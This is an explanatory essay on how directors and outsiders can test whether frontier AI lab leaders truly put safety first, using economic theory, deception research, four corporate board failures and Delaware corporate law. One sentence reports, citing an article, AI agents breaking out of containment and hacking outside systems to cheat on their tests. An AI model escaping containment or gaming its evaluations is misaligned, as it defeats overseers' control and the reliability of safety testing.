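# How Boards and Outside Parties Can Verify the Real Priorities of Frontier AI Lab Leaders

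## What a leader's priorities are, and why statements reveal little about them

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their leaders warn that such systems could endanger humanity and say that their own companies put safety first. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Many observers doubt such statements. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators said that the two companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

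A lawsuit raised this question, but the verdict did not settle it. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and Altman in 2024, accusing them of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case went to trial in spring 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* described the central issue as whether either man would put AI safety ahead of money and control. CTV News reported that, over 11 days of testimony and argument, each side accused the other of caring more about money than about the public. The jury rejected Musk's claims after two hours of deliberation, but *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) noted that the jurors did not rule on the merits.

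### Priorities as trades

A leader's priorities are how much of one goal the leader will give up for another when safety conflicts with speed, revenue or control. Hardly any lab leader would accept every risk for any gain, however small, and one who refused all risk would never release a model. *Characteristics of Patient Safety* (Woods and Cook, 1999), which is about medicine, observes that all real work trades risk against other goals and that pressure changes how much risk people accept. The same applies to AI labs. The statement "safety comes first" is therefore incomplete unless the leader adds how much delay, income or authority they would give up for a given reduction in risk.

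Suppose two chief executives, Hart and Moreau, run separate labs. Both have promised for three years to put safety first, and both pay for a large safety team. Both have also released every model on schedule, because no test had found a problem. Then, nine days before a launch, each safety team finds that the new model sometimes gives useful help with making a pathogen. Neither team can tell how often this happens, and each asks for six more weeks. A competitor will launch in two weeks, and each lab's finance department estimates that waiting would cost $300 million. Hart waits, while Moreau launches on the planned day and lets the testing continue afterward.

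Until that week, nobody could have told Moreau's priorities from Hart's. Their speeches, budgets and release records matched because neither had yet had to give up something else they wanted for safety. Moreau could also have avoided the conflict by never running the pathogen test. The lab would then have had no result to delay the launch for, and its record would have looked as clean as Hart's. Even the launch decision shows only how each leader responded to one particular delay, since Moreau might have accepted a week and Hart might have refused six months.

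### Sincerity, honesty, competence and drift

A sincere commitment is one that the leader would keep even if it brought no reputational or commercial gain. Strategic positioning is safety talk or action that a leader chooses to gain an advantage in talent, investment, regulation or goodwill. Leaders can have both motives, and sincere leaders also welcome goodwill, so the fact that a lab profited from a safety measure does not show whether its leader's commitment is sincere.

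A leader's honesty is a separate question from their priorities. A leader who cares a great deal about safety may still mislead the board, for instance by hiding a bad test result in the belief that a pause would let a less careful rival take the lead. Another may truthfully tell the directors that growth comes first. The Musk trial shows how easily the two questions can be confused. Axios reported that Musk's lawyers attacked Altman's credibility in cross-examination, and Altman answered that he believed he was honest and trustworthy. Even if the jury had settled whether he was, it would not have known how many weeks of delay he would accept for a given reduction in risk. Dishonesty matters here mainly because a leader who misleads directors deprives them of one way to learn that leader's priorities.

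Observers also confuse honesty with competence. A truthful, well-intentioned leader may run a lab that botches its own tests. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) reports four meta-analyses, which pool the results of many earlier studies. One of them compared 66 behavioral cues with people's judgments about who was lying. An impression of incompetence correlated strongly with a judgment of deception (0.59, where 1 would be a perfect match), so a fluent, well-briefed chief executive probably gets some unearned credit for truthfulness.

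Priorities can also drift, changing under pressure without anyone deciding to change them. *How to design a safety organization* (Woods, 2012) describes how this happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Under pressure to be faster, better and cheaper, people who were working hard to cope gave up tasks that served long-term goals such as safety. Safety margins shrank, but the evidence was scattered across departments, so managers made riskier and riskier decisions without realizing it. A leader in that position could sincerely say that safety comes first and be wrong. Woods also noted that investment in safety matters most when an organization has the least to spare for it, which applies to any lab in a race. A promise that a founder made in good faith at a small research company is therefore weak evidence of that person's priorities several years and many billions of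 dollars later.

### Why the sincere and the strategic give the same speech

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and could make it just as easily if it were false. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) presents the classic model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not and sends a message about it, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. The more similar their preferences, the more information the message can carry.

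*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains the logic with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability, and an employer who does not. If Sally would enjoy a demanding job only if she is able, and would otherwise be miserable in it, she has no reason to lie and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better, she may want it whatever her ability. In the paper's example, an able Sally gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the easy one, while a less able Sally gets 2 and 1. Both would say they are able, so the employer learns nothing and still thinks the chance that she is able is 50%. It offers her the easy job, which is worth 1.5 to it on average, against 0.5 for the demanding one, so an able Sally gets 0 even though she told the truth.

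A lab leader who talks about safety is in Sally's second situation. Sincere and strategic leaders both want recruits, directors and regulators to believe that safety comes first. In September 2026, Altman and other technology chief executives said that there are incentives to limit advances in AI, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI boss ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety* (2026). Some or all of them may have meant it, but the statement doesn't help us tell which. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if the leader is sincere than if the leader is not. If 90 in 100 sincere leaders would give a certain speech and so would 90 in 100 strategic ones, the ratio is 1, and the speech should not change anyone's mind about whether the leader is sincere.

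Some talk is still informative. Farrell and Rabin argued that talk conveys something when the speaker has only a limited reason to exaggerate, and they noted that people seem to lie less than game theory suggests they should. When a chief executive tells the board that a training run has failed, both sides usually want the problem fixed, so the board can use the information. Warnings about catastrophe may hurt a company by frightening customers or inviting regulation, but they are a costly signal of sincerity only if an insincere leader would be unwilling to accept that harm. Such a leader might accept it if the warnings help the company shape its own regulation, since that benefit may outweigh the harm.

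Ordinary companies offer a rough check on the theory. *The Value of Corporate Culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) examined the websites of S&P 500 companies and found that 85% had a section on their culture and values. About 70% advertised integrity and respect. These advertised values had no significant correlation with performance, which the paper explained by suggesting that values are easy to claim, so everybody claims them. But in surveys of employees at more than 1,000 firms, productivity and profits were higher where staff saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical. Performance is not the same as priorities, and a correlation does not prove a cause, but employees seem to have known something about their managers that outsiders could not learn from the website.

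### Judging a leader in person

A large body of research suggests that directors will struggle to tell whether a leader is lying, even when they meet face to face. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. In a typical study, 41 people with no training or equipment each judged 16 short messages from strangers, usually half of them true and half of them lies. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly accepted 61% of the truths but also believed about 53% of the lies. A listener's belief that a statement is true therefore has a likelihood ratio of 61 to 53, or about 1.15.

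The things that a director might count on to do better helped little:

- **Experience.** Police officers, judges, auditors, job interviewers and other supposed experts did no better than other people who judged the same messages.
- **Watching the speaker.** Judges who saw video without sound scored about 50.5%, close to pure chance. Hearing the words helped more than seeing the face.
- **Familiarity.** Earlier exposure to the speaker raised accuracy from about 52% to 56% in controlled comparisons. It also made judges more inclined to believe the speaker.
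- **High stakes.** Speakers with a strong motive to be convincing looked less truthful whether or not they were lying.

Bond and DePaulo stressed a serious limitation of these experiments, which is that the judges had to decide on the spot and could not check anything. Outside the laboratory, people who describe how they discovered a lie say that it took days, weeks or months, and that physical evidence or a third party revealed it. This is a reason for a board to spend less time on the interview and more on the records.

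*Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) tested whether software could detect deception by executives with real money at stake. The study started with 29,663 transcripts of American companies' quarterly earnings calls from 2003 to 2007. It labeled a call deceptive if the company later made a serious correction to that quarter's accounts. It used four definitions of "serious," the strictest of which required an enforcement release by the US securities regulator charging fraud or material misstatement. A statistical model counted words in 19 categories and ranked calls it had not seen before. Given one deceptive and one truthful call at random, the model ranked the deceptive one as more suspicious 57–63% of the time for chief executives and 58–67% for chief financial officers, depending on the definition, compared with 50% by chance. Deceptive chief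 executives used more extremely positive words, fewer anxious ones and more phrases like "you know."

That is better than chance but of little use for judging any one person. Under the strictest definition, flagging the most suspicious tenth of chief executives' calls caught about 25% of the deceptive calls, along with 10% of the truthful ones. Because only 1.6% of the calls in the sample were deceptive, about 96% of the flags were false alarms.

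Lies are even harder to detect in what lab leaders say about their priorities. A company's accounts are right or wrong on the day it publishes them, and researchers can use later corrections to identify the wrong ones. A leader who says "safety comes first" is predicting their own conduct and may fully believe the prediction, in which case there is no lie to detect.

### Who wants to know, and what they can see

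Many groups have a reason to ask about a lab leader's priorities, and each sees a different part of the company. The table shows what each group can usually see, though contracts and laws can widen or narrow that access.

| Who | What they decide | What they normally see | What they normally miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directors | Whether to appoint, keep or remove the chief executive | Board papers, meetings with the leader, budgets | Arguments and drafts that managers settle before the papers go out |
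| Trustees, such as those of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake and elect a majority of its directors | Who sits on the board | What the company and its directors tell them | Daily operating decisions |
| Investors | Whether to put money in, and on what terms | Accounts, forecasts, presentations | Internal safety tests and disputes over them |
| Regulators | What to require, and whom to investigate | Filings, and answers to the questions they ask | Problems that no rule obliges the company to report |
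| Outside evaluators | Whether a model or a safeguard passes a test | The systems and documents that the company opens to them | What leaders do with the findings |
| Staff | Whether to stay, object or leave | Decisions in their own team, often as they happen | Board discussions and talks with investors |
| Journalists and the public | Whom to believe, and what to demand of politicians | Speeches, published policies, products, court records, leaks | Most of the rest |

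Staff see the most of how a lab handles a conflict between safety and a launch date, but they have little say over who leads it. Directors can dismiss the leader, but they learn about the company mostly from papers that the leader's subordinates prepare. Woods warned of a similar problem for internal safety offices, which managers can keep away from real decisions and busy compiling irrelevant statistics.

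### The case for ignoring intentions

If leaders' priorities are this hard to see, perhaps outsiders should set binding rules, check whether companies obey them, and leave the leaders' motives alone. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued that AI labs should run like nuclear plants. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future*, Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, called for enforceable standards and independent oversight, with voluntary commitments as only a start. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, took a related position when he joined OpenAI's nonprofit board. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) advises the rest of the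 world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

A good rule binds sincere and strategic leaders alike, and it stays in force when a leader leaves. It also guards against drift and incompetence, which sincerity does not cure. Relying on rules is probably the right approach for regulators and members of the public, who cannot choose who runs a lab.

It does not work for those who appoint, keep or remove the leader, because they have to predict conduct that no rule foresees. Guiso and colleagues, drawing on earlier theorists, argued that a company's values matter where nobody can properly regulate choices in advance. Their example was good customer service, which a contract cannot secure because slightly poor service is hard to prove and damages the company's reputation only later. Safety testing has the same weakness, since a team can look a little less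 hard for a problem and still complete every required test. Rules for new dangers are even harder to write. According to Nguyen's article, in the summer of 2026 AI agents broke out of their containment and hacked outside systems to cheat on their tests. Someone at the company has to decide what to do in the first hours of such an event, and the rules will cover only part of it.

Both camps want evidence from conduct but differ over what to do with it. A regulator only has to determine whether Moreau broke a rule by launching on the planned day, while Moreau's directors have to decide who will be in charge of the next launch.

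## How boards misread executives at Enron, Theranos, Wells Fargo and Boeing

Directors at Enron, Theranos, Wells Fargo and Boeing kept trusting what managers told them until a bankruptcy, a newspaper investigation, a legal settlement or a second plane crash forced them to reconsider. These cases are useful here because investigators and courts later obtained emails, minutes and slides, so we can often compare what executives told directors with what others in the company knew at the time.

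### Enron

Enron, an energy trader, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it went bankrupt in December 2001. Some of its reported profits came from deals with partnerships called LJM, which its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and partly owned. He therefore had an interest on both sides of each deal. Enron's code of conduct forbade this, but the board waived the rule for him three times in 1999 and 2000. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002) reconstructed how this happened from more than a million pages of documents and interviews with 13 directors.

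Enron's executives presented Fastow's LJM partnerships to the board as a good bargain. In June 1999 Enron owned shares in a technology company that had cost it $10 million and were now worth about $300 million. The executives said the first partnership would protect Enron against a fall in the share price "at no cost to Enron" and would also pay it $50 million. Although insurers do not normally pay their customers, the directors approved the plan by telephone three days after the papers were faxed to them. The one-hour meeting also covered a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East. In May 2000 managers told the board's Finance Committee that the second partnership had brought Enron more than $2 billion in cash flow in six months and had a projected return of about 18%. Five months later, LJM gave its own investors a figure of 69%.

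In May 1999 a specialist at Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, wrote that the idea of a venture run by the finance chief was "terrible from a business point of view." David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, agreed and replied that Andersen would insist on board approval. They did not send their doubts to the directors, who seem to have received the request for approval without hearing the objection.

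Andersen did give the board some warning, but directors who wanted reassurance could also find it. In February 1999, Andersen partners gave the Audit Committee a one-page sheet that rated several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. The committee's chairman, Robert Jaedicke, a former accounting professor, later said he did not recall hearing that any practices "push limits." He did recall that when the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, it usually expressed comfort. In a handwritten note for the meeting, Duncan wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these," but that many of them pushed limits.

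The directors also relied on safeguards they never tested. In October 2000, managers told them that three senior officers would approve every deal with LJM. Enron's president, Jeffrey Skilling, was one of the three, but he later testified that he had not known he had this duty. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow. The Audit Committee reviewed the deals once a year, for 15 to 30 minutes, from a bare list. The 2001 list had an entry for "Raptors I, II, III, IV," although the directors later insisted that they had known of only three Raptor deals.

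A director could have asked to read the approval sheets for the deals, which were usually a few pages long. Some sheets were missing signatures, and some deals had no sheet. LJM's annual report to its investors would have shown the high returns LJM was claiming. One director received the prospectus for the second partnership in the mail, as a possible investor, and threw it away unread.

After the collapse, the directors said that managers and auditors had concealed the problems from them. The Senate subcommittee replied that the board had known about much of what was wrong and had authorized it. According to HeraldNet's *Taking stock of Enron’s board*, the board's own inquiry, led by a new director, William Powers, found that managers had withheld important information from the board, but also that the board had not fully understood the significance of some of what it received.

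### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos to make blood tests cheap and fast. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018) accused Holmes, the company and its former president, Ramesh Balwani, of raising more than $700 million by exaggerating or lying about the company's technology and finances. The Guardian's *Theranos and its founder Elizabeth Holmes charged with 'massive fraud'* (2018) reported that Holmes and the company settled without admitting or denying wrongdoing. In January 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors.

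Theranos's directors included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, and Jim Mattis, a Marine general. None of them was an expert in laboratory medicine. KFF Health News' *Theranos CEO To Be Barred From Company, Pay $500K* reported that their reputations gave the young company credibility, and quoted the regulator's charge that the company had staged misleading demonstrations of its technology. Public evidence about what Holmes told the board is thinner than in the other three cases, because the charges concerned investors. But Mattis testified at her trial that while he was a director he did not know Theranos was running blood tests on other manufacturers' machines.

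The contrary evidence was in the laboratory. Tyler Shultz, a young employee and George Shultz's grandson, complained to Holmes in 2014 about failed quality checks. Balwani sent a scornful reply, and George Shultz sided with the company. The public learned of the problem from the Wall Street Journal, which found that the company had doctored research and ignored quality-control tests, according to Institutional Investor's *SEC Charges Theranos' Holmes and Balwani With Massive Fraud*.

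A director with no medical training could have asked which machine ran each test, or had an outside hospital analyze the same blood samples and compare the results. Acting on a bad answer would have been harder, because Holmes held a majority of the votes until the 2018 settlement and could have replaced the directors if they had tried to remove her.

### Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo set sales targets that many branch employees could not meet honestly, and some opened accounts that customers had never asked for. The bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which four independent directors oversaw, describes what Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branches, told the board about this.

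In April 2015 Tolstedt told the board's Risk Committee that 93% of branches had acceptable sales quality and that complaints to the ethics hotline had fallen by 10%. The committee found this too optimistic and wanted to hear more. In May, after Los Angeles sued the bank, the committee asked for the total number of employees dismissed for sales abuses. In her presentation, Tolstedt put the number at 230, blamed individual misconduct and said that the bank's controls were working. Several directors left believing that the total was 200 to 300, largely in Southern California. The bank's internal investigators had counted 1,229 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014, together about 11 times the number Tolstedt gave.

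The figure of 230 came from one investigation, which had screened for employees who changed at least 50 customer telephone numbers in three months, a trick for avoiding quality-control calls. An earlier draft of the presentation had said that the bank dismissed about 1% of branch staff for sales abuses in 2013 and 2014. Someone removed that figure during a conference call, and nobody the investigators interviewed could remember why. Judging by the emails, it was most likely removed because Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for the branches, argued that it was unreliable and Tolstedt supported her. The head of internal investigations had defended the figure.

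| When | What the directors received | What the bank's data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2014 | Scattered mentions of sales misconduct in long committee papers, and none in the lists of main risks | Dismissals and resignations over sales abuses rose from 61 in one quarter of 2007 to 447 in the last quarter of 2013 |
| May 2015 | 230 dismissals | 2,522 dismissals and resignations in 2013 and 2014 |
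| May 2016 | 1,327 for 2014 and 960 for 2015 | The same |
| September 2016 | About 5,300 dismissals since 2011, which directors learned from a settlement with a regulator | The same |

Bad information was only part of the problem. By December 2015, two senior directors had told the chief executive, John Stumpf, that Tolstedt could no longer lead the branches effectively. Two months later, the board's pay committee nonetheless accepted his advice to treat her like the other senior executives. Most directors still thought the trouble was mainly in California and that the total was about 230. Tolstedt kept her job until the end of July 2016.

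Directors had an obvious interest in a report that said managers had misled them. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called the report only nominally independent and noted that it appeared two weeks before a shareholder meeting. A leading adviser to shareholders had recommended votes against all four of the directors who oversaw it. Tolstedt, on her lawyers' advice, declined to be interviewed. The report's broad judgments about her character therefore deserve some caution. The missing total is better established, because the investigators could compare the board's papers with their own count.

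A director could have asked the head of internal investigations, without Tolstedt in the room, for every dismissal since 2007 by year and region. The director could also have asked for the share of new accounts that customers put money into. The bank already tracked this figure, and it had fallen from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012.

### Boeing

On October 29, 2018, a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), a Delaware court opinion, describes what the directors heard next. Its account comes from the stockholders' complaint and the documents behind it, and the case settled before a trial could test that account.

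Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the board about the crash a week later. In a half-page email, he said the company believed the fleet was safe, and he did not mention MCAS. When the Wall Street Journal reported that Boeing had withheld information about the system from airlines and pilots, he told the directors that the article was "categorically false" and blamed the crew. He invited them to an optional call on November 23, the first time they convened after the crash.

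By then Boeing was already rewriting the software. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aircraft, had estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would suffer a fatal crash every two to three years, and Boeing had reached the same conclusion in its own analysis. In 2015 an engineer had already asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, and in the summer of 2018 a manager at the 737 factory wrote that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing airplane.

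None of the employees' warnings reached the directors. Complaints about aircraft safety went to an internal review board that ranked below the most senior officers and had no link to the company's board. No board committee was responsible for overseeing aircraft safety, and the directors did not regularly discuss it at board meetings. The agenda for a two-day board meeting in December 2018 gave five minutes to a legal memo that included the crash. In February 2019 the directors decided to delay any investigation of their own until the regulators had finished, unless they later judged one appropriate. Thirteen days later a second 737 MAX crashed, this time in Ethiopia, killing 157 people.

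Boeing's directors could have asked, without any engineering knowledge, how likely another crash was before the software fix was ready and who had calculated that likelihood. The chief engineer could have answered without the chief executive present. Delaware judge Morgan Zurn concluded that the stockholders had alleged enough to proceed with a lawsuit claiming that the directors had breached their legal duty to monitor the company.

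On November 7, 2018, the regulator ordered changes to the flight manual. Muilenburg warned the finance chief in an email that the manual must not become "a compliance item that restricts near-term deliveries." He was weighing a safety measure against output nine days after 189 people had died. The email does not prove that he would have accepted any risk to keep deliveries going, but a director could learn more about his priorities from it than from his later statement to the board that safety was "our top priority."

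### What the four boards had in common

In each case, the people whose work was in doubt shaped what others heard about it. They did not need false numbers to do this. The 230 dismissals were real, and the $2 billion in cash flow from LJM may have been too, so checking each figure for accuracy would have done little good. Directors have to decide which figure they want before they see the slides, define it precisely, and get it from the person who does the counting.

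A correct figure can mislead without context. Stumpf learned in late 2013 that the bank was dismissing about 1% of branch staff each year for sales abuses, and he took comfort in the other 99%. He may have been sincere, but the rate per employee had quadrupled in six years, and he does not seem to have asked why. Trends can mislead too. Dismissals and resignations fell after 2013, so Tolstedt had some grounds for saying things were improving, but they remained far more common than the directors knew.

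After the second Boeing crash, Muilenburg added safety figures to his monthly report for the first time, but they covered lost workdays, injuries and near misses among employees. Those figures could all have been excellent while the planes remained dangerous. A frontier lab could make the same mistake by reporting how many safety tests it ran, when the directors need to know what the tests found and what they could have missed.

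Choosing directors for prestige rather than expertise explains the board's failure at Theranos well, but it is a poor explanation for Enron, where an accounting professor chaired the Audit Committee and a British chartered accountant was a member. They understood accounting and still did not open the files. Boeing falls somewhere in between. According to three people who attended the meeting that approved the 737 MAX in 2011, no director asked whether fitting larger engines to an old design would affect safety. Expert directors are better able to think of such questions, but their expertise is wasted if they accept a summary as the answer.

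Dissent tended to travel back to the people it was about:

- **Enron.** In March 2001 a company lawyer criticized how Enron approved its deals with LJM. He addressed the memo to two of the officers who had been approving them.
- **Wells Fargo.** When a regional head discussed sales pressure with the bank's chief risk officer, Tolstedt told her to stop speaking to him and to others outside the branch business.
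- **Boeing.** After the second crash a director, Arthur Collins, proposed giving a whole board meeting to quality and safety. The lead director forwarded his messages to Muilenburg.

Collins's proposal also suggests why directors hold back. He wrote that the board should present the meeting carefully, so that nobody would think it had lost confidence in management. At Enron, directors could remember only two occasions in many years when anyone had voted against the majority, and the board did not routinely meet without managers present. A director in such a group has to break a friendly routine to ask for a document, and the request looks like an accusation. The request is much less awkward when the board asks every executive for the same documents every quarter.

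### The boards that nobody investigated

Any list like this has a serious weakness, because investigators study boards after disasters, not boards that trusted an honest chief executive. Some of the supposed warning signs may be just as common in healthy companies.

In an invented example, executives are seriously misleading 20 boards out of 1,000. Of those 20 boards, 18 receive optimistic summaries, but so do 784 of the other 980, because most executives are optimistic. A director who receives such a summary should therefore raise the estimated chance of being misled only from 2% to about 2.2%, even though an inquiry into the 20 failures would find optimistic summaries in 90% of them and might call this a red flag. Managers also remove a figure the directors had asked for at 8 of the 20 misled boards and at 20 of the 980 others. A director who discovers such a removal has an 8 in 28 chance,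 or about 29%, of being misled. That is well short of proof, since managers sometimes have honest doubts about data, but it is enough to justify asking for the figure again, along with any doubts about it.

Hindsight adds another distortion, because a reader who knows which danger came true will find early traces of it in old papers far more easily than a director could have. The Senate subcommittee charted more than a dozen incidents that should have worried Enron's board, but the directors encountered them over three years, mixed with everything else on their agendas. Wells Fargo's managers typically sent the board 20 to 40 top risks each quarter. According to HeraldNet, Herbert Winokur, an Enron director who sat on the board's own inquiry, objected that the report criticized the Fastow decision "with the benefit of hindsight."

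One way to correct for hindsight is to look for people who reached the same judgment before the outcome. The Andersen specialist condemned the LJM idea before the first partnership existed. Wells Fargo's Risk Committee thought Tolstedt's presentation too rosy more than a year before the scandal broke nationally. Four months before the second 737 MAX crash, the regulator produced an estimate of further crashes. These judgments show that a reasonable person could have seen the danger at the time. They are stronger evidence than the testimony of experts who told the Senate in 2002 that they were amazed by Enron's board.

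Even this test is imperfect, because somebody in a large company will have warned about almost anything. An engineer's worried email is weak evidence until a director knows how often such emails turn out to be right. Comparisons with other companies help more. The Boeing stockholders said many other aviation companies did have board-level oversight of safety. Collins recalled opening every board meeting at Medtronic, a medical device maker, with product quality and safety, before finances. He thought this mattered but admitted that its effect was hard to quantify.

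The lessons that hold up are worth following even if the executives are honest. Reading a few of the original files behind a summary takes a director an afternoon, as does meeting privately with the person who counts the incidents. A way for safety complaints to reach the board without passing through the chief executive is useful even if the chief executive is trustworthy, because an honest one can also fail to hear bad news. These four cases give little reason to distrust a confident leader or a unanimous board vote, since many sound companies have both.

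### Where a frontier lab differs

Boeing's directors could at least have asked for a number that already existed. A frontier lab may have no such number, because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon. The result also depends on how hard the testers try, so managers can influence it by limiting the time or staff for testing, before anyone writes a summary. Directors therefore need to ask about tests the lab shortened, postponed or never ran, as well as the results.

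Lab directors also have less time than Boeing's did. Boeing's board first convened 25 days after the first crash, and the second crash came 132 days after the first. In the example of Hart and Moreau, the test result arrived nine days before the launch. A quarterly safety report would have been a great improvement at Boeing, but it would have come too late in that example. A lab's board needs a rule, adopted before any launch is pending, that certain findings go to the directors immediately.

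Directors' incentives also differ at an AI lab. At all four companies the hidden problem eventually cost stockholders a great deal of money, so even directors who cared only about returns had good reason to look for it. A lab could profit for years from a risk that falls mainly on the public, and directors who serve its investors faithfully might then have little desire to know about that risk.

Enron's investors could not inspect Fastow's partnerships, but anyone can try to make a publicly released AI model misbehave. A director can then compare what outside testers find with what managers reported. This does not work for models that a lab uses only internally.

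The most important difference is that a lab leader with the wrong priorities may have nothing to hide. Somebody kept Fastow's profits and the branch dismissals from the directors. A chief executive who always chooses the launch date over another month of testing can do so openly, with a plausible reason each time. To notice the pattern, directors have to keep their own record of what the safety staff recommended and what the leader decided. If they act on it before any disaster, as OpenAI's board did when it dismissed Altman in 2023, they will have no official inquiry to prove them right.

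## What directors and trustees may see, and what they can do with it

To compare the safety staff's advice with the leader's decisions, directors need documents that managers may not offer them. The law mostly favors directors who ask for these documents. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives directors much broader access to company records than it gives stockholders.

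### A director's right to inspect

Section 220(d) of the Delaware General Corporation Law entitles a director to examine the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job, without evidence of wrongdoing. If managers refuse, the director can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that the purpose is improper. In *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013), the court called the right "essentially unfettered" and said it normally covers advice from the company's lawyers, because a director is one of their clients.

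The same decision listed three situations in which a company may keep legal advice from a director: the director agreed to this in advance, the board openly formed a committee without that director, or the director and the company have become such clear adversaries that the director can no longer expect to be a client of the company's lawyers.

The main danger for a director who has begun to doubt the chief executive is being treated as the company's legal adversary and losing access to its legal advice. Suppose Moreau's lab asks its lawyers to review the pathogen test after the launch. A director who requests the review as a matter of routine will probably get it, but one who has already told colleagues that Moreau should go may be told that the review is confidential legal advice and that the lawyers no longer act for that director. The director can still demand the raw test results, which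 don't become legal advice just because a lawyer has read them, but may have to sue for them, and even a fast case can take months.

It is therefore best to ask for records before there is a dispute. Chief executives who sit on the board, as Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei do, have the same right to see records as other directors. Directors who want to investigate a chief executive in confidence need a committee with its own lawyers, and the board has to create it openly. The right to see records also ends when a director leaves the board, so anyone who can remove a director can stop an inspection.

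### The duty to look

Directors have a legal duty to monitor as well as a right to inspect. The duty is named after *Caremark* (1996), a case about a health care company that paid about $250 million after its employees illegally paid doctors for referrals. The Court of Chancery said that directors must try in good faith to set up a reporting system that would bring such problems to their attention. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed that directors are liable only if they set up no system or consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness is not enough, and stockholders rarely win these suits.

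*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding for a company's central risks. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell. According to the stockholders' complaint, the board had no committee for food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it, although managers had received alarming test results. Blue Bell argued that it had followed the food regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors had to make some effort of their own to monitor it. The judge in the Boeing case applied the same reasoning to aircraft safety.

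In *McDonald's* (2023), the Court of Chancery held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas. The case concerned a head of human resources who had allegedly ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. By the same logic, a lab's chief scientist or head of security who sees a serious warning has a legal duty to report it upward, and can cite that duty to a chief executive who would prefer to keep it quiet. The stockholders' case eventually failed, partly because the directors had responded to the warnings once they knew of them.

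The risk of a dangerous model seems at least as central to a frontier lab as the risk of listeria is to an ice cream maker. But most successful claims involve a company that broke the law, and no specific rule covers many of the worst things a model could do. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a case against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company whose hacked product had exposed thousands of customers, in part because the stockholders could not point to a law that the company had broken. The oversight duty is still a good argument for creating a safety committee, but a board can formally satisfy it with one that meets on schedule and learns little.

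### What stockholders can still get

Stockholders have always had weaker rights than directors. They need a proper purpose, and if they suspect wrongdoing, they must first show a credible basis for that suspicion. Until 2025, a persistent stockholder could sometimes obtain executives' emails, which is how the Boeing stockholders got the many emails they quoted.

Delaware narrowed stockholders' access to corporate records in March 2025. The amended law limits an ordinary request to specified formal documents, such as the charter, recent minutes, annual financial statements and the materials directors received for their decisions. The stockholder must precisely describe the purpose of the request and the records sought. A court can order more only in limited circumstances, for instance when the stockholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that a specific record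 is essential.

The board's papers now matter more because they are most of what a stockholder can expect to see. That also gives managers a reason to keep awkward facts out of them. An honest board can counter this by recording what it asked for, what it received and what managers refused to provide.

### From a right to a routine

While everyone is on good terms, the board should adopt a standing resolution that names the records any director can get directly from the people who keep them:

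- the original reports of safety tests, including drafts
- the safety team's written advice on each launch, with its date
- requests for more testing time or computing power, and the answers
- the incident log and any staff complaints about safety
- contracts with outside evaluators, and their reports before the company edits them.

Directors should also meet without the chief executive at every regular meeting, and see the heads of safety and security separately. A lab's board could give its safety committee the same powers over outside evaluators that American law gives a listed company's audit committee over the outside auditor. Since 2002, the audit committee has had to hire, pay and supervise the auditor and set up a channel for complaints about the accounts. It must also have the authority to engage its own lawyers at the company's expense. The board could also require the safety committee's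 consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety or cuts that person's pay.

Chief executives can fairly object that a head of safety who reports to two bosses may take every ordinary disagreement to the board, and that product managers may stop sharing half-formed ideas. Limiting the direct line to launches, incidents and refused requests would help. Letting the chief executive reply in writing would also help, because the directors would then hear both sides, which did not happen at Wells Fargo.

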